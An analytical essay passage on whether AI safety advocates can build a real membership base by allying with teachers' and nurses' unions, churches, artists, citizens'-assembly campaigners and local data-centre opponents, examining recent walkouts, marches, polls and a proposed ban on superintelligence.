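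Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, could not go to New Orleans but helped to draft the text. She told Nguyen that the union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", because FLI's views resembled the union's rules for using AI in schools. She added that the AFT might have pushed child safety alone, but lawmakers would be more nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives made the same demand.

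Weingarten holds an elected office, so she has a better claim to speak for teachers than the director of a think tank has to speak for the public. But teachers join a union for better pay and protection at work. Many have probably never considered whether governments should prohibit superintelligence, and neither the Declaration nor Nguyen's article mentions a vote by members. A union can endorse a statement after a few conversations at headquarters. To get its members to act, local officers would have to explain the issue at meetings and persuade people to give it time they could have spent on their next contract.

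Some leaders signed without committing their organisations. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual, and the association isn't on the list of organisations. Black churches sustained the bus boycotts with meetings and collections, which a national leader's signature does not provide. It would mean more if congregations held their own meetings about AI or took a collection for a campaign.

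The length of the list is a poor guide to how many people the listed organisations represent. The list includes a travel website, a record label and several one-person businesses alongside the AFT, and some organisations appear twice.

The Future of Life Institute also cites its *New Poll* (2026) as evidence that the public agrees. In the poll, 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. People with no settled opinion still tend to pick a side when given only two statements, so this figure probably overstates how many had a firm view. A politician also can't tell from the poll how many of them would turn up to a meeting.

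Joe Allen of Humans First told the people in New Orleans that nobody could "engineer" a pro-human movement and that they could only inspire one. He thought a statement of principles might help, but that no amount of money or media would be enough.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a newer body with a similar name, relies even less on ordinary members. It has more than 50 member organisations, which it describes as working in technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research. Its founders include the businessman Frank McCourt and FLI's Anthony Aguirre. Its steering committee includes FLI, McCourt's Project Liberty and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, but no union or church. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work and test campaign messages, which helps professional advocates but does not give them a membership base.

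### The walkout to "Freeze AI"

On 20 October 2026 Irreplaceable, an organisation launched that August, held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Its founders were climate activists and leaders from civil-rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

Irreplaceable asks for "a say" for ordinary Americans in how companies use AI, "a stake" in the wealth it creates, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that could threaten human existence. Only the slowdown is specific to AI safety. The organisation puts it beside complaints about jobs, children and electricity bills, which many more people already share.

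In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable says it wants to build a base in 2026, bring unions, nurses, parents and faith leaders into a coalition in 2027, press every candidate for an answer in 2028, and have binding federal rules in force by 1 January 2030. This schedule is sensible for organising people but hard to reconcile with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Someone who thinks AI could become uncontrollable within two years would find 2030 far too late.

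It is unclear who pays for Irreplaceable. The group accepts donations from the public through ActBlue, a fundraising platform that progressive campaigns use. A job advertisement, *Operations Director / Manager*, may show that it had larger backers before it had any supporters. The advertisement does not name the employer, but it describes a new AI organisation with almost the same aims as Irreplaceable, due to launch in late summer 2026. The employer offered $130,000 to $170,000 a year and promised "real resources". Covering that salary from dues of $60 a year would take about 2,200 to 2,800 members.

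If the advertisement was Irreplaceable's, the group almost certainly started with patron funding, as most American citizen groups have. That isn't improper, but since Irreplaceable calls itself "people-powered", it would be wise to name its largest donors before an opponent does.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* at first listed 18 partners, and Irreplaceable later added four. Three of the 22 were AI safety groups: Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race, and Evitable, whose chief executive is the AI researcher David Krueger. The others included the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Public Citizen and one labor union, National Nurses United.

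Turnout seems to have been modest. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office and reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, but gave no national total. If every rally had been that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part. The true figure could be several times higher, because a rally in New York or on a large campus may have drawn hundreds. Even so, two dozen is very few for the city where OpenAI has its headquarters, six weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation made AI front-page news.

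With 22 partners and 50 places, the organisers had spread the call widely but had probably not persuaded many of the partners' members to leave work or class. Getting people to walk out takes weeks of conversations, much longer than adding a partner's logo to a website, and the organisation making the call was two months old.

### What nurses turn out for

National Nurses United has about 225,000 members, and some of them are willing to risk arrest over AI. In August 2026 hundreds of nurses and their allies stopped traffic in eight cities, according to the union's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026). They wanted hospitals and elected officials to cut ties with Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software.

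A week after the October walkout, National Nurses United called another day of action in six cities. In its invitation, *Join union nurses’ Protect Our Patients and Our Vote*, the union asked healthcare executives to protect patients, refuse to cooperate with the Trump administration and support fair elections. The invitation did not mention freezing AI.

The nurses' objections come from their work. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) reports that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 experienced nurses and replaced them with AI software. The nurses had gone on strike only months earlier for a new contract, which included protections against automation. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse there and a member of the union's executive committee, said the layoffs violated that contract.

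Their union had already shown it could organise a strike, which is a much greater commitment than a march. But the dispute shows why nurses might not see a pause as their most urgent demand. A treaty to stop the development of more powerful systems would not shut down the software that replaced the 12 nurses, but a court or an arbitrator could give them their jobs back by enforcing the contract.

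### The London march of 5 December

In Britain, Pull the Plug led a "March Against The Machines" on 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's march. Hundreds of people walked from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mills. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, helped organise it.

Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists the organisers' complaints, including misinformation, surveillance, AI training on copyrighted work, pressure on public services and environmental damage. It doesn't list human extinction, although one placard at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us". The form invited people to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, student or trade union bloc. A union bloc gives existing members an easy way to take part with colleagues, though offering one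 doesn't prove that many trade unionists came.

The march called for regulation and democratic oversight of AI. Pull the Plug wants binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts before deciding. After the march, it held an assembly to discuss the results of what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull the Plug wants a binding citizens' assembly to decide. An assembly might vote for a pause, or it might decide that AI should stay out of schools and welfare offices but leave the most advanced research alone. Pull the Plug would have got what it asked for even in the second case. The two groups can march together as long as they don't have to choose between a binding assembly that rejects a pause and a pause that no assembly has approved.

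People in these campaigns also disagree about how urgent the danger is. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put an astrophysics degree on hold to campaign. The article also covers artists who object to companies using their work without permission. An artist can accept a settlement and a licensing fee, which would do nothing to prevent the extinction Rehman fears.

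### Local opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres have been more successful at stopping what they oppose than any other part of the opposition to AI. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these campaigns, had counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states by March 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Both amounts are probably much higher now, given the results of the November 2026 ballot measures.

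These groups have several advantages that AI safety groups lack. Residents can see the site, they often know each other, and a local council usually has to approve the building at a meeting they can attend. A council member who ignores them may lose the next election by a few hundred votes. They are a real constituency, at least while the application is open. But many may dissolve once the developer withdraws, because their members joined to stop one building.

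Counting local victories greatly overstates their effect on AI development. If a company plans ten data centres of equal size, residents block four, and the company builds three of those elsewhere, it loses only a tenth of its planned capacity. It may also move abroad, as Anton Leicht warns would happen under a national moratorium.

Companies can also buy off opposition without slowing down. A developer that pays for its own power station and water supply addresses two of the most common complaints. Residents would have good reason to accept, and AI safety groups would have gained nothing except perhaps some delay.

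Unions are divided over data centres too. Construction unions often support the projects because their members build them. An AI safety group that joins a local campaign may therefore find union members among both its allies and its opponents.

### Where the demands meet

Some campaigns can attract both AI safety groups and people with other concerns about AI. The petition *No AI money in politics* asks politicians to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. It complains about bosses who force AI on their workers, surveillance, and local officials who sign secrecy agreements for data centres. AI safety groups oppose the super PAC for different reasons. Signatories don't have to agree on a policy, so the petition can't show what they would support afterwards.

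In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. The bill was much closer to what AI safety groups want than the moratorium on data centres that Sanders had proposed in March. It came five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to the resignation. Sanders already had a large following among people worried about jobs and corporate power, and his move suggests that an alliance can sometimes bring a politician towards AI safety, as well as bring AI safety groups towards the politician.

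The table compares what such a pause would do for several groups with what else might satisfy them.

| Group | What its members want most | Would a pause on advanced AI provide it? | What could satisfy them without a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital nurses | Staff, not software, caring for patients | No, the software already exists | Contracts that limit automation |
| Teachers | Safe use of AI in schools | Very little | Rules on chatbots for children |
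| Actors | Control over their faces and voices | No | A law requiring consent and payment |
| People living near data centres | Lower bills and no building site | Partly, if companies then need fewer data centres | A different site or a separate power supply |
| Pull the Plug's supporters | A public say over AI | Only if the public chose it | A binding citizens' assembly |

None of these groups has an obvious reason to oppose the bill, and some of their members will support it because they also fear a catastrophe. But each group could drop out if the government or a company offered it the concession listed in the last column. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried something like this in 2025, when they offered to exempt child safety and performers' likenesses from the moratorium on state laws. A better-drafted offer might have removed parents and performers from the opposition while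 leaving states unable to regulate the most dangerous systems.

AI safety groups could also accept a law that requires testing of the most powerful models but does nothing for nurses or actors, and then leave the alliance. Unions therefore have reason to be wary of them as allies.

### What would AI safety groups have to give?

An alliance is more likely to last if each side works on the other's demands before it needs something in return. For AI safety groups, that might mean sending volunteers to a nurses' picket line, paying for a lawyer to examine an automation clause, or supporting a bill on electricity prices. This would take time away from work on extinction risk, and donors who gave money to prevent a catastrophe may object.

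Some groups have already begun working on issues that matter to unions. The Alliance for Secure AI was founded by Brendan Steinhauser, an early organiser in the conservative Tea Party movement. In March 2026 it launched a website to track job cuts in which AI was cited as a factor, and by April it had counted more than 127,000. The figure is a rough guide at best, because employers may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Even so, the website gives the group something to discuss with a union whose members have never worried about losing control of AI.

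Other AI safety groups can join a broad campaign and keep their own goal. Humans in Control took part in the October walkout while still seeking a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Keeping a separate goal is easier than taking up other groups' issues, but it gives partners less reason to ask their members to help.

The bargain also needs to reach the members. Suppose the AFT's leaders agreed to support a ban on superintelligence in exchange for help with a law on AI in schools. If the union then emailed all 1.8 million members and 0.1% of them called their representatives, the 1,800 calls would average about four for each of the 435 House seats, far fewer than the 22 per legislator that made a difference in Michigan. The same number of callers would have more influence in a single state, where each member of a 150-seat legislature would receive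 12 calls.

AI safety groups could test their support in a few union branches or congregations. Each could hear the arguments, vote on whether to support a particular bill, and ask its members to contact a legislator about it. The number of members who did so, and who did so again a few months later, would be much better evidence of a membership base than another national leader's signature.
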